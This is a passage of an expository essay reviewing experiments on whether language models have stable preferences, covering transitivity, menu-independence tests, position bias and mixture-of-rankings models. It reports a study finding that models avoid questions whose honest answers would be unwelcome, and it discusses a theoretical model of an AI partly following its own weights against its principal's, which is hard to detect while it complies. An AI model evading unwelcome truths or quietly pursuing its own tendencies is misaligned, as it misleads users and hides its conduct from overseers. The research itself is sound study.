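If two countries have the same slope a and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). A slight preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model responds weakly to the number of people, since a rate of ten to one requires a d of only 2.3a. With a = 0.1 and a variance of 1 for each outcome, a d of 0.23 is enough, and the model would choose the Japanese over the same number of Americans only 56% of the time.

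Critics also objected to the prompt's wording. It describes the options as observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer, so a model might compare two pieces of news instead of deciding who lives. One critic reran part of the experiment with options that also stated who would die, and two OpenAI models then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The utilities may be coherent within one wording, but their sizes may not hold under another.

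Pooling the two orders can also hide preferences, because a model that always answers A gets a pooled split of 50–50 on every pair, just like an indifferent model. This hardly matters if position determines the answer only when the model values the two outcomes about equally. If position also determines the answer on other pairs, pooling makes real preferences look weaker than they are.

### A mixture that random answers would also fit

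Song and colleagues also pooled both orders when they gave Tversky's gambles to language models in 2025. They tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, half trained only to predict text and half also tuned for chat. They used five sets of five gambles and wrote the prizes and probabilities in six ways. Each model answered every question ten times in each order, which gave 20 answers per pair and 60,000 in total.

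Each combination of model, gamble set and format had two Bayes factors, one for weak transitivity and one for mixtures of rankings. Of the 600 factors, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat-tuned models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt combined percentages with dollar signs. The mixture usually had the higher Bayes factor, most consistently in the models without chat tuning.

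This doesn't show that those models had several rankings. A model that always picks the first gamble splits every pair 10–10 after pooling. The posterior distribution is then symmetric around 1/2 for every pair, so all patterns of majorities are equally probable and the Bayes factor for weak transitivity is exactly 1. The Bayes factor for the mixture is about 19, close to the maximum of 20, because even splits lie at the centre of the region that mixtures allow. A model that chose at random would usually get a similar result. The method can detect some intransitive choices, but a high Bayes factor for the mixture may mean that the model's choices didn't depend on the gambles.

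### Sixty sets of moral judgments

An experimenter can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities separately for each order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) does this with moral violations. One question might ask which is worse, a runner cheating in a marathon or a woman throwing her cat across the room. Each violation represents one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

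Seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers took their examples from an existing collection that human raters had scored for severity. They sorted the examples into six blocks, from most severe to mildest, and presented each block in two orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities. They ran all the models without reasoning and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" at the first token.

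They tested each set for weak transitivity and for a stricter version in which every choice must agree with one ranking at least 90% of the time. They also used linear programming to check whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the probabilities. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

| Model | Weak transitivity | 90% version | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
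| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Weak transitivity holds in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than expected by chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majorities over seven options are transitive. Most of the failures are small, because 15 of the 24 sets that violate weak transitivity contain a single cycle among their 35 triples, and reversing one majority would produce a consistent ranking. Wasson and colleagues nevertheless describe this structure as partial and unstable.

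The low score for mixtures is partly due to how the condition works when a model is nearly certain. The triangle inequality is equivalent to

p(z,x) ≤ p(y,x) + p(z,y)

Suppose a model ranks x above y above z, but picks y over x 0.1% of the time and z over y 0.1% of the time. If a mixture of rankings produced these choices, the model would pick z over x at most 0.2% of the time. If it does so 5% of the time, no mixture fits, although the model easily passes the 90% test. At least three of the 60 sets pass the 90% test and fail the mixture test, two of them from GPT-5.2.

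Exact probabilities can therefore reveal violations that are far too small to detect by counting answers. The paper doesn't give the numerical tolerance of its mixture test, so it is unclear how many of the 47 failures are that small. The number of failures also depends on the temperature, which was 1, but the number of sets that satisfy weak transitivity does not.

### Rankings that reverse with the prompt

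Swapping the two examples in each question changed the ranking, or the triples that violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In 14 of the 30, each order gave a transitive ranking. The two rankings disagreed on at most three of the 21 pairs in nine of these 14, all from GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek. They disagreed on at least 17 pairs in the other five, which came from Grok, Gemini and Llama 4. In Grok's fourth block, physical harm ranked as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

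A bias toward one position could cause such a reversal, and it could also make the answers transitive. Suppose an experimenter writes every pair in the order of a fixed list, and the model always picks the first option. Its answers then rank the items in list order and pass all three tests. When the experimenter swaps the options, the answers rank the items in reverse order and pass again. Grok's only set of answers to pass all three tests comes from a block in which swapping the options reversed 20 of the 21 judgments. Transitive answers in one order are therefore weak evidence of a ranking until the experimenter has tried the other order.

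### How averaging creates an orderly ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, as many studies of AI values do. For four of the five models, all except Llama 4, the averages satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture condition. Gemini's averages met both conditions even though none of its individual sets fit a mixture.

An invented example with three options shows how this can happen.

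| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Ranking | Does a mixture fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | x, y, z | No |
| Options swapped | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | z, y, x | No |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.485 | 0.55 | x, z, y | Yes |

The two orders produce opposite rankings, and neither order's probabilities fit a mixture of rankings. Their average does fit a mixture, but its ranking matches neither order's. Averaging cancels strong preferences in opposite directions and leaves probabilities close to 1/2, where the triangle inequality is easy to satisfy.

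If each set of choice probabilities fits a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. The average can also fit when the separate sets do not. Averaging can either create or remove violations of weak transitivity. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set has a consistent ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

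All four averaged rankings put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study with human participants. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches the model's ranking in none of its 12 sets. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders, although Wasson and colleagues claim that it also matches none.

They conclude that averaging created an illusory structure. This is a fair warning for predicting the answer to a single prompt, but averaging over the two orders is also a standard way to remove position bias, and Buchanan and Foster do it with log-odds. If Gemini has a weak but consistent tendency to pick one violation as worse, and a strong bias toward one position, only the average would show that tendency.

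Averaging over the six blocks is harder to defend, because it treats throwing a cat and hitting a pupil with a ruler as the same option. The agreement among the models may also reflect the severity of the examples rather than the principles behind them, since human raters judged the physical-care example worse than the loyalty example in every block.

### More inconsistency than independent noise allows

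Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that language models have several rankings. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task under four wordings and in both orders, and repeated each comparison several times.

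They first tested strong transitivity. For every triple, they measured how far the probability for the two outer items fell short of what strong transitivity requires, then averaged the shortfalls. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, so they needed a baseline. They computed each item's average win rate, assumed that the probability of x beating y rises with the difference between their win rates, and fitted the best non-decreasing curve. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve.

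The real shortfall exceeded the simulated ones in nearly every case. When the test was repeated separately for each wording and order, every excess was significant at the 5% level, so pooling wordings and orders can't be the only cause. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. In one example, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B favoured sacrificing a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

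Chawla and colleagues describe the baseline as covering any random utility model, but they mean models whose noise is independent and identically distributed across items. The result is strong evidence against Luce's model and Thurstone's Case V. It doesn't refute random utility models in general, which allow correlated noise and can violate even weak transitivity, or the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which have unequal variances and so can also violate strong transitivity.

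### Fitting several rankings at once

Their alternative is itself a random utility model. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's model for pairs, with the log-weights as scores. Chawla and colleagues combine up to five such models. For each comparison, the chooser draws component k with probability π(k). With probability α(k) it flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the component's scores θ:

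p(x,y) = the sum over k of π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × 1/(1 + e^(θ(y,k) − θ(x,k)))]

The coin flips represent cases in which a model refuses to judge and picks at random.

The effective number of components summarizes a fit and is the exponential of the entropy of the weights. Two components with equal weights give 2, and two with weights of 90% and 10% give 1.4. The next table lists the estimates, some of which are less reliable because the fitting procedure didn't converge well.

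| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Adding components to a mixture never worsens its best fit to the same data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted held-out pairs. They split the pairs into fifths and predicted each fifth with models fitted to the other four. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas.

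However, the number of components doesn't track the violations of strong transitivity. Gemma 4 has a typical excess shortfall of about 3 percentage points on both the moral dilemmas and half-lives, yet a single component describes each task. On jokes its excess is only 1 point, but the fit has three components. Something other than a mixture of this kind must cause some of the violations.

The components can also reflect mistakes about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two components and 41st in its main one. A model that sometimes gets one fact wrong will appear to have several rankings, even though we wouldn't call them competing preferences.

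### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Wasson and colleagues rarely found a mixture of rankings that fit, while Chawla and colleagues often found a mixture of Bradley–Terry components useful. Chawla and colleagues' model is more restrictive, because each Bradley–Terry component is itself a mixture of rankings, as is a coin flip. If no mixture of rankings reproduces a table of probabilities, no combination of Bradley–Terry components can either.

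| | Wasson and colleagues | Chawla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options per set | 7 | 50 |
| Probabilities | Read at the first token | Estimated from repeated answers |
| Wordings and orders | One wording, each order separate | Four wordings and both orders pooled |
| Reasoning | Off | On in some models |
| Question about mixtures | Does one fit exactly? | Does one predict better than a single ranking? |

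The last row accounts for much of the disagreement. A mixture can predict hidden pairs better than a single ranking and still not match the exact probabilities. Sampling error hides small mismatches when researchers estimate probabilities by counting sampled answers, but a test of exact probabilities can reject a mixture that is off by a fraction of a percentage point.

Pooling answers across prompts also favors the mixture model. If a language model follows one ranking when the prompt casts it as a professional comedian and another when it doesn't, the pooled answers will look like a mixture of two rankings, even though each prompt has only one. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test of strong transitivity within single prompts but fitted the mixtures to the pooled answers, so some of the mixture components may correspond to prompt wordings or presentation orders.

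Random answers have a similar effect. If a model flips a coin on 20% of questions, it goes against even its firmest preference 10% of the time. If it prefers x to y and y to z, each with that error rate, the triangle inequality allows it to pick z over x up to 20% of the time. The limit is much tighter for GPT-5.2, which is often nearly certain.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Fixed utilities with identical independent noise are too simple for the models that Chawla and colleagues tested, and several rankings often give a better approximation. For the first-token answers that Wasson and colleagues read, even an unrestricted mixture of rankings usually doesn't fit exactly.

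### Film choices that are more consistent than predicted

In a study of films, the Bradley–Terry model instead predicted too many cycles. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models to make 20,000 choices each between pairs of films from a list of 200. All eight preferred critically acclaimed films to commercial hits that critics had ignored. Depending on the language model, 3.8–12.7% of the triples that could be checked violated weak transitivity. The fitted Bradley–Terry model predicted 16.1–19.9%, and coin flips would give 25%.

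Jee and Shaw correctly conclude that the choices are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but the comparison sets a low standard. They ran the models at temperature 0, and when they repeated a question ten times, 96–100% of the answers agreed with the majority. The Bradley–Terry simulation draws every answer at random. The study also deliberately paired films with similar scores, for which the simulated answers are close to coin flips. A model with a slight but fixed preference between two such films gives the same answer every time, so it produces fewer cycles than the simulation.

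For a model that answers almost deterministically, a better baseline is a single ranking without noise, which would produce no cycles. By that standard, cycles in 3.8–12.7% of triples are a real departure from a single ranking. Position bias may account for some of them, because the researchers randomized the order of the two films in each question.

The ranking also depended on what the question asked for. Jee and Shaw asked four of the models in three different ways which film they preferred, and the rankings had an average correlation of about 0.85. When they asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the preference rankings fell to about 0.3. Pooling the answers to both kinds of question would therefore give evidence of at least two rankings.

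### What several rankings could mean

Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament because its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and each answer might express the view of a different kind of author. They fitted their mixture to human judgments of the same moral dilemmas and found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, gives priority to doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the largest human component, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's two main components resemble neither of these human ones, so a model's components needn't correspond to identifiable groups of people.

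A mixture could also arise if the model applies a different standard to each prompt, as in the film study. Or the model could change its criteria between questions, judging one pair of jokes by their wordplay and the next by how offensive they are.

An experimenter can check whether differences between prompts produced the extra components by fitting the mixture to one wording and order at a time. If the extra components disappear, they came from pooling different prompts. If they remain, they could reflect simulated authors or changing criteria, which can't be distinguished from the share of answers for each pair. For example, if a model follows the ranking x, y, z half the time and z, y, x the other half, every pair splits evenly whether the model keeps one ranking for a whole conversation or draws a new one for each question.

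The two explanations predict different combinations of answers. If the model adopts an author and keeps that author's ranking, it should pick x over y in exactly the conversations where it picks y over z. If it draws a new ranking for each question, the two answers should match this way only half the time. To test this, an experimenter can let the model write an opening passage, copy the conversation, and ask one question in each copy, so that the model can't read its first answer and make the second consistent with it. Repeating this with many openings would show whether each opening fixes a ranking.

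This experiment requires some text before the answer. When a model answers with its first token, the same prompt always gives the same probabilities, and one draw doesn't affect the next. A mixture of rankings may describe those probabilities, but there is no earlier choice of author or criterion to carry over to the next question.

A model that chose at random on each question would also give matching answers half the time. To distinguish random choice from changing criteria, researchers could group the model's choices by the criterion its written reasoning mentions and check whether each group follows one ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest a similar analysis of reasoning to validate their components. A model's stated reasons may not determine its answer, so a stronger test would be to edit the reasoning, for example by changing the criterion from wordplay to offensiveness, and check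 whether the choices then follow the new criterion's ranking.

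## Whether the axioms can separate preference from stochastic output

A language model could pass every test of menu independence and transitivity without preferring anything. To infer a preference from its choice probabilities, a researcher needs an argument with four premises:

1. The model's output is a choice among the options on the menu.
2. The choice probabilities satisfy the axioms across menus.
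3. A noisy utility maximizer could produce any choice probabilities that satisfy the axioms.
4. If a noisy utility maximizer could produce all of something's choices, that thing has preferences.

Premise 3 is a theorem for suitable axioms. IIA with positive probabilities is sufficient, but regularity is not when there are four or more options. Experiments test premise 2. Buchanan and Foster come close to making the whole argument. They treat their axioms as conditions for interpreting scores as a stable utility. All twelve models failed IIA, but they still conclude that their findings broadly support treating language models as "agents with stable and measurable preferences".

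### Five test cases

- **An urn** holds six balls for option a, two for b and one for c. The experimenter takes out the balls of any option that isn't on the menu and draws one of the rest.
- **A model comparing cities** has to name the one with the most people. It gives each city a probability in proportion to its population estimate, and its estimates for a, b and c are 6, 2 and 1 million.
- **A shopper swayed by decoys** picks phones A and B equally often. Phone D has as much memory as A but a shorter battery life. She picks A over D 98% of the time and B over D 90% of the time. When all three are on offer, she picks A 60% of the time, B 38% and D 2%.
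- **A model that always picks the first option** ignores what the options are. The experimenter shows it every menu in every order and averages the results.
- **A model imitating a character** answers as a frugal student described in the prompt, who picks soup, a sandwich or steak with weights of 6, 2 and 1.

| | IIA | Regularity | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
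| Model comparing cities | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Shopper swayed by decoys | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Model that picks the first option | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model imitating a character | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The shopper violates IIA and regularity because adding the decoy raises her probability of choosing A from 50% to 60%. She also violates strong transitivity. She picks B over A half the time and A over D 98% of the time, so strong transitivity requires her to pick B over D at least 98% of the time, but she picks B over D less often than that.

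The model that always picks the first option chooses every option equally often when averaged over orderings, like random draws from an urn with one ball per option. But if the experimenter asked about each pair only once, with its two options in random order, the answers would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, as coin flips do.

These five cases are idealized. Chawla and colleagues found that real models slightly violate strong transitivity when they compare cities, and a model imitating a fickle student would fail whatever tests the student fails. Still, of the five, only the shopper fails any of the tests, and she is the only one whose preferences nobody would dispute.

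### Why passing is not enough

The urn, the model comparing cities, and the model imitating the student all produce the same table of choice probabilities, with ratios of 6:2:1 on every menu. If any of them has no preferences, premise 4 is false.

A defender could reply that the argument stops at premise 1 because an urn doesn't choose. That seems right, but we exclude the urn because we know how the experimenter draws the balls, not because it violates the axioms. Premise 1 also needs outside knowledge in the other cases. The model that picks the first option is selecting a position, and the experimenter has wrongly described its options as portfolios or phones. The model comparing cities is selecting an answer to a question. If the question changes to which city is smallest, its ranking reverses, although its population estimates haven't changed.

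Another reply is that "preference" need only mean a summary of choices, which is how many economists use the word. Premise 4 is then true by definition, and the urn prefers a to b. The summary is useful because the choices on a few menus predict the choices on all the others. But we normally expect someone who prefers soup to steak to give something up for soup, to order it in other restaurants, and to be at least satisfied when it arrives. The choice probabilities on a fixed set of menus don't support any of these expectations.

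Wasson and colleagues make a similar point about moral judgments. They distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving those answers because of the moral considerations at stake). They regard a transitive ranking as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values, since a process with no moral content could also produce one. For example, a model that always condemned whichever act had the longer description would rank all acts consistently.

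### What a failure shows

The shopper's failures don't count against her having preferences, because they have ordinary explanations. The decoy may make her notice memory more, or she may find it easier to compare A with D than B with D. But the failures do show that a model with fixed utilities and independent noise of the same kind for every phone can't describe her choices. Her violation of regularity also rules out every other random utility model whose distribution of utilities stays the same across menus.

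Failing weak transitivity seems more serious. Wasson and colleagues illustrate why with a system choosing among three military targets. It rates making civilians watch soldiers die as worse than destroying an ally's tanks, destroying the tanks as worse than destroying a religious site, and destroying the site as worse than making civilians watch. No scale of wrongness fits all three judgments, however well the system justifies each one.

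This argument works for a system that always gives the same answers, as long as the wrongness of each act doesn't depend on the alternative. It is weaker when answers vary. The advisor who teaches in three buildings follows a transitive ranking each day, yet her majority choices form a cycle. Nobody can say which meeting place she prefers overall, but each choice still reflects her ranking that day.

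If the choices violate the triangle inequality as well, no mixture of rankings fits them either. Even this doesn't prove the chooser has no preferences. Tversky's Subject 1 made cyclic choices, but they depended on money and odds in an orderly way.

A money pump is not specifically a sign of intransitivity, because a trader can also exploit people whose tastes vary but who have no preference cycle. In the traditional argument that cycles are irrational, someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a little to swap y for x, then x for z, then z for y, and end up with what she started with and less money. But a trader can also profit from someone who prefers tea on half of all days and coffee on the others, by charging her for a swap whenever her taste changes.

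### Evidence beyond the axioms

Other experiments could separate the five cases. An experimenter could change the labels, order and wording, raise the price of the favoured option, or give the chooser a new task in which the same preference should matter.

| | Same choices after a change of order? | Responds to a higher price? | Same ranking in a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn | Yes | No | No |
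| Model comparing cities | Yes | No | No |
| Shopper swayed by decoys | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Model that picks the first option | No | No | No |
| Model imitating a character | Yes | Yes | Only while it plays the character |

We can now distinguish the shopper from the urn and from the models that compare cities or pick the first option. The model imitating a character is still hard to distinguish from the shopper, because it can reproduce any response its character would give.

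Real language models often choose differently when the options are reordered. Wasson and colleagues, for example, found that moral rankings reversed when they swapped the options. These order effects are most informative when they are large, because people's choices also depend somewhat on order, and a model with a small position bias can still have strong and stable tendencies among the options themselves.

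### Prices, quality and the reason for buying

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested how twelve models respond to stakes by having them choose between standard and premium versions of products such as kitchen knives, in about 140,000 trials. For the ten models whose token scores were available, the experimenters also varied price and quality separately. All ten became less likely to choose the premium version when its price rose and more likely when its quality improved. On average, doubling the premium-to-standard price ratio lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the ratio of quality scores raised it by 44. An urn or a model that always picked the first option would not respond to changes in price or quality.

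The choices also depended on why the buyer was shopping. Some prompts gave a reason associated with pleasure, such as a treat for having earned a small reward, while others described an ordinary, practical purchase. The average model chose the premium version more than twice as often with the first kind of prompt. Describing the purchase as a treat raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised them by only 36%.

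Example shopping problems about unrelated products also affected the models' choices. Sun and colleagues put eight of these before the test question, leaving out what anyone had chosen so the models couldn't copy the decisions. The models chose the premium version 74% of the time when all eight examples involved shopping for pleasure, and 49% of the time when all eight were practical.

A model with a stable preference could still choose differently between the same two products when the buyer's reason for shopping changes. A buyer who mentions a treat reveals something about what she wants, and a good shopping assistant should take that into account. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring the user's preferences, which might also explain why the most capable models in their sample were the most sensitive to context. An experimenter could test this by stating the buyer's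 budget and tastes in every prompt. If the reason for shopping still changed the choice, inference about the buyer would be a less likely explanation.

If the models are inferring what the buyer wants, their choices can respond sensibly to price and quality and still reveal little about any preference of their own. The utility function that best fits the choices would mainly describe the buyer's preferences.

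### Choosing a task and then doing it

People's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from their choices when something is at stake, so economists try to attach consequences to choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 models from ten providers. Each model had to name one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then begin or complete that task. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

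In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with exactly twice as many items as the other. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and humorous expansions of acronyms). When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of text, most models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, so reply length alone doesn't explain their choices. This difference was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the difference had a correlation of 0.83 with a general measure of capability.

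Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the tasks also differ in how easy it is to make a mistake. Every extra temperature is another chance to give a wrong answer, while an extra metaphor can hardly be wrong. A model trained with rewards for correct answers might therefore learn to favour short lists of calculations. Repeating the experiment with a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying the same word many times, would help separate the two explanations.

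In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The questions were 180 from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and 20 "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, the researchers asked models to write whatever they liked and then derived questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories typically implied a 97% chance of choosing the former.

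This shows that the subjects models write about when free to choose match the questions they pick. The match is evidence of a stable pattern but not necessarily of enjoyment, because models may pick the question whose answer is the most typical text for them to produce. The leisure questions were also written by a language model, and Wang and colleagues found that models generally prefer well-written questions. They acknowledge that features correlated with their categories could explain the results.

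More surprisingly, models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. With other features held constant, having an unwelcome answer lowered a question's chance of being picked from 50% to about 14%. Testing the choice axioms would not have revealed this tendency, which could matter a great deal to a user who needs such an answer.

The third experiment used professional tasks from nine economic sectors. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. To save money, the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

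Wang and colleagues argue that the choices in their experiment have real consequences for the models. The comparison with people is weakest here. Economists pay their subjects money because they already know that people want it. The consequence for a model is that it has to produce one text instead of another, and whether that matters to the model is part of what the experiment is supposed to find out. The design does improve on purely hypothetical questions, because a model can't say it prefers one task and then do another.

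If models cared about getting what they choose, offering it as a reward should improve their work. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. This counts against the idea that the preferences transfer to new tasks, although a model that already works as well as it can would not improve even if they did.

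Position bias complicates these results too. On the Quora questions, six of the 20 models had a bias strong enough to turn an even choice into at least a 76–24 split. The estimated preferences correct for this, but the counts of cycles don't. More capable models produced fewer cycles, but this trend weakened when the researchers left out the strongly biased models, and for the professional tasks it was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. The model's output is indeed incoherent in such cases, but a cycle caused by position bias is no evidence of how the model ranks the tasks.

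### Measuring a preference that researchers installed

One way to check a measurement is to apply it to something with a known value. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios according to their formula, with a risk aversion they had picked. For each training menu, they adjusted the model's weights to bring its log-odds closer to those the formula implied. They then estimated the model's risk aversion from menus they hadn't used in training.

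| | Original model | Almost risk-neutral target | More risk-averse target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target risk aversion | – | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Estimated risk aversion | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Shift from adding an inferior portfolio, in points of return | about 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The estimates are close to the targets, but both targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals. Buchanan and Foster say the targets lie within them, but their standard errors give intervals of about 0.000081–0.000093 and 0.00453–0.00459. The misses hardly matter in practice, since each changes the difference in utility between the two portfolios in their sample prompt by less than 0.03 points of return.

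The last row of the table converts their IIA scores into points of return, as before. By this measure, training made the choices far less dependent on the menu. The more risk-averse version scored worse than the original model on the uncorrected index (0.80 against 0.92), but only because its scores respond much more strongly to the portfolios.

The experiment shows that the method can recover a utility function when one determines the choices. It also shows that menu dependence is not a fixed property of the model. It is less clear whether the researchers installed a preference, because a spreadsheet with the same formula would produce the same choices and pass the same tests. The evidence for a preference would be more persuasive if the trained model also became more cautious in tasks it hadn't trained on, such as choosing insurance or planning a trip with uncertain connections. Buchanan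 and Foster leave other domains to future work.

### Two utilities in one set of choices

When a model acts for someone else, its choices may reflect both that person's preferences and some tendency of its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, separates the two with what he calls the Luce Alignment Model. The user, or principal, has Luce weights u, and the system has its own weights v. With probability α, called compliance, the system chooses as the principal would, and otherwise it follows its own weights:

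p(x, A) = α × u(x) / (the sum of u(y) over every y in A) + (1 − α) × v(x) / (the sum of v(y) over every y in A)

In Suleymanov's example, the principal gives x, y and z weights of 3, 2 and 1, the system gives them 1, 2 and 3, and α is 1/2.

| | x from {x, y} | y from {x, y} | x from {x, y, z} | y from {x, y, z} | z from {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
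| System alone | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Observed choices | 7/15 | 8/15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Adding z changes the odds of x against y from 7:8 to 1:1, so the observed choices violate IIA even though both sets of weights are fixed. The system's favourite is z, which takes half of the choices the system makes for itself but only a sixth of those it makes for the principal. The remaining choices between x and y therefore reflect the principal's tastes more than before. Suleymanov proves that this kind of mixture violates IIA on some menu whenever compliance is partial and the two sets of weights are not proportional.

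If a researcher can also observe the principal's choices, she can use the violation to find α. She tries a value of α, subtracts that share of the principal's choices from the observed ones, and rescales the remainder. Only the correct value leaves choices that satisfy IIA. With α = 1/2, the remainder gives x and y odds of 1:2 on both menus, which are the system's own odds. With α = 1/4, the odds are 0.73 on the smaller menu and 0.83 on the larger one.

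When a system always chooses as its principal would, its choices can't show whether it shares her preferences or merely complies with them. The difference matters if compliance later weakens, because a system with opposite preferences could then do much more damage than one that shares hers. A researcher who sees only the system's choices can usually recover both sets of weights if there are at least four options, but she can't tell which set belongs to the principal, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α gives the same choice probabilities.

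The model predicts that every violation of IIA gives the same α. It also predicts that adding an option never raises the probability of another, because a mixture of two Luce models is a random utility model. The largest shifts that Buchanan and Foster measured probably violate this second prediction, in which case partial compliance alone can't explain them.

But the Luce Alignment Model assumes that the system has a utility, which is what premise 4 was meant to establish. The weights v cover whatever the principal's weights don't explain, including a habit of favouring familiar brand names. Suleymanov's paper is purely theoretical, but a useful experiment would give the same system several principals with different tastes and estimate v for each. If the estimates agreed, they would describe a tendency of the system rather than of any one principal, whether or not we call it a preference.

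### Dispositions and predictors

Wang and colleagues' definition of preference as a disposition to choose has a lot in its favour. We attribute preferences to animals and young children on the same basis, without first settling what they experience. A disposition also covers what the chooser would do if the labels, prices or tasks were different, which a record of past choices does not. This answers the objection that an urn is disposed to yield one kind of ball, because the urn's disposition depends only on the number of balls of each kind.

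A drawback of this reply is that it makes preference a matter of degree. A disposition that persists when the labels change may not persist when the wording changes, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes stable enough to count as a preference. Under this definition, the frugal student's taste for soup is also a preference of the model for as long as the prompt describes the student. A dispositional theorist can accept this and say that the model has different preferences in different contexts.

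An AI safety writer known as porby rejects that description in an FAQ on what he calls goal agnosticism, written when GPT-4 was current. On this view, a model trained to predict text can imitate a chess player who wants to win, and the imitated player can be said to have preferences about the board, but the model as a whole has none. A utility function can also describe the model, but only in terms of which output follows which input. A goal-agnostic system has no preference about the outside world that holds across all inputs, and a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to be that of a dangerous agent with its own goals.

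The argument for this view is based on training. Suppose a model learns to predict both ordinary chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If the goal of losing pieces affects its predictions in ordinary chess, the predictions get worse and training corrects them. The model therefore has to make each goal depend on the game. As the training text includes more authors with different aims, fewer goals could improve the predictions in every context. The argument doesn't apply to a model trained only to predict one particular person, and the *FAQ* accepts that such a model would not be goal agnostic.

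On this account, whether a model passes or fails the axioms is only weak evidence about the model as a whole. Rankings that change from one prompt to the next don't make it inconsistent, because its utility is over outputs given inputs, not over the options being ranked, and stable rankings may come from imitating one consistent character. One objection is that a utility of this kind can fit any behaviour, including a person's. The *FAQ* replies that such a fit isn't enough to make a system goal agnostic, and that it must also be impossible to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the world.

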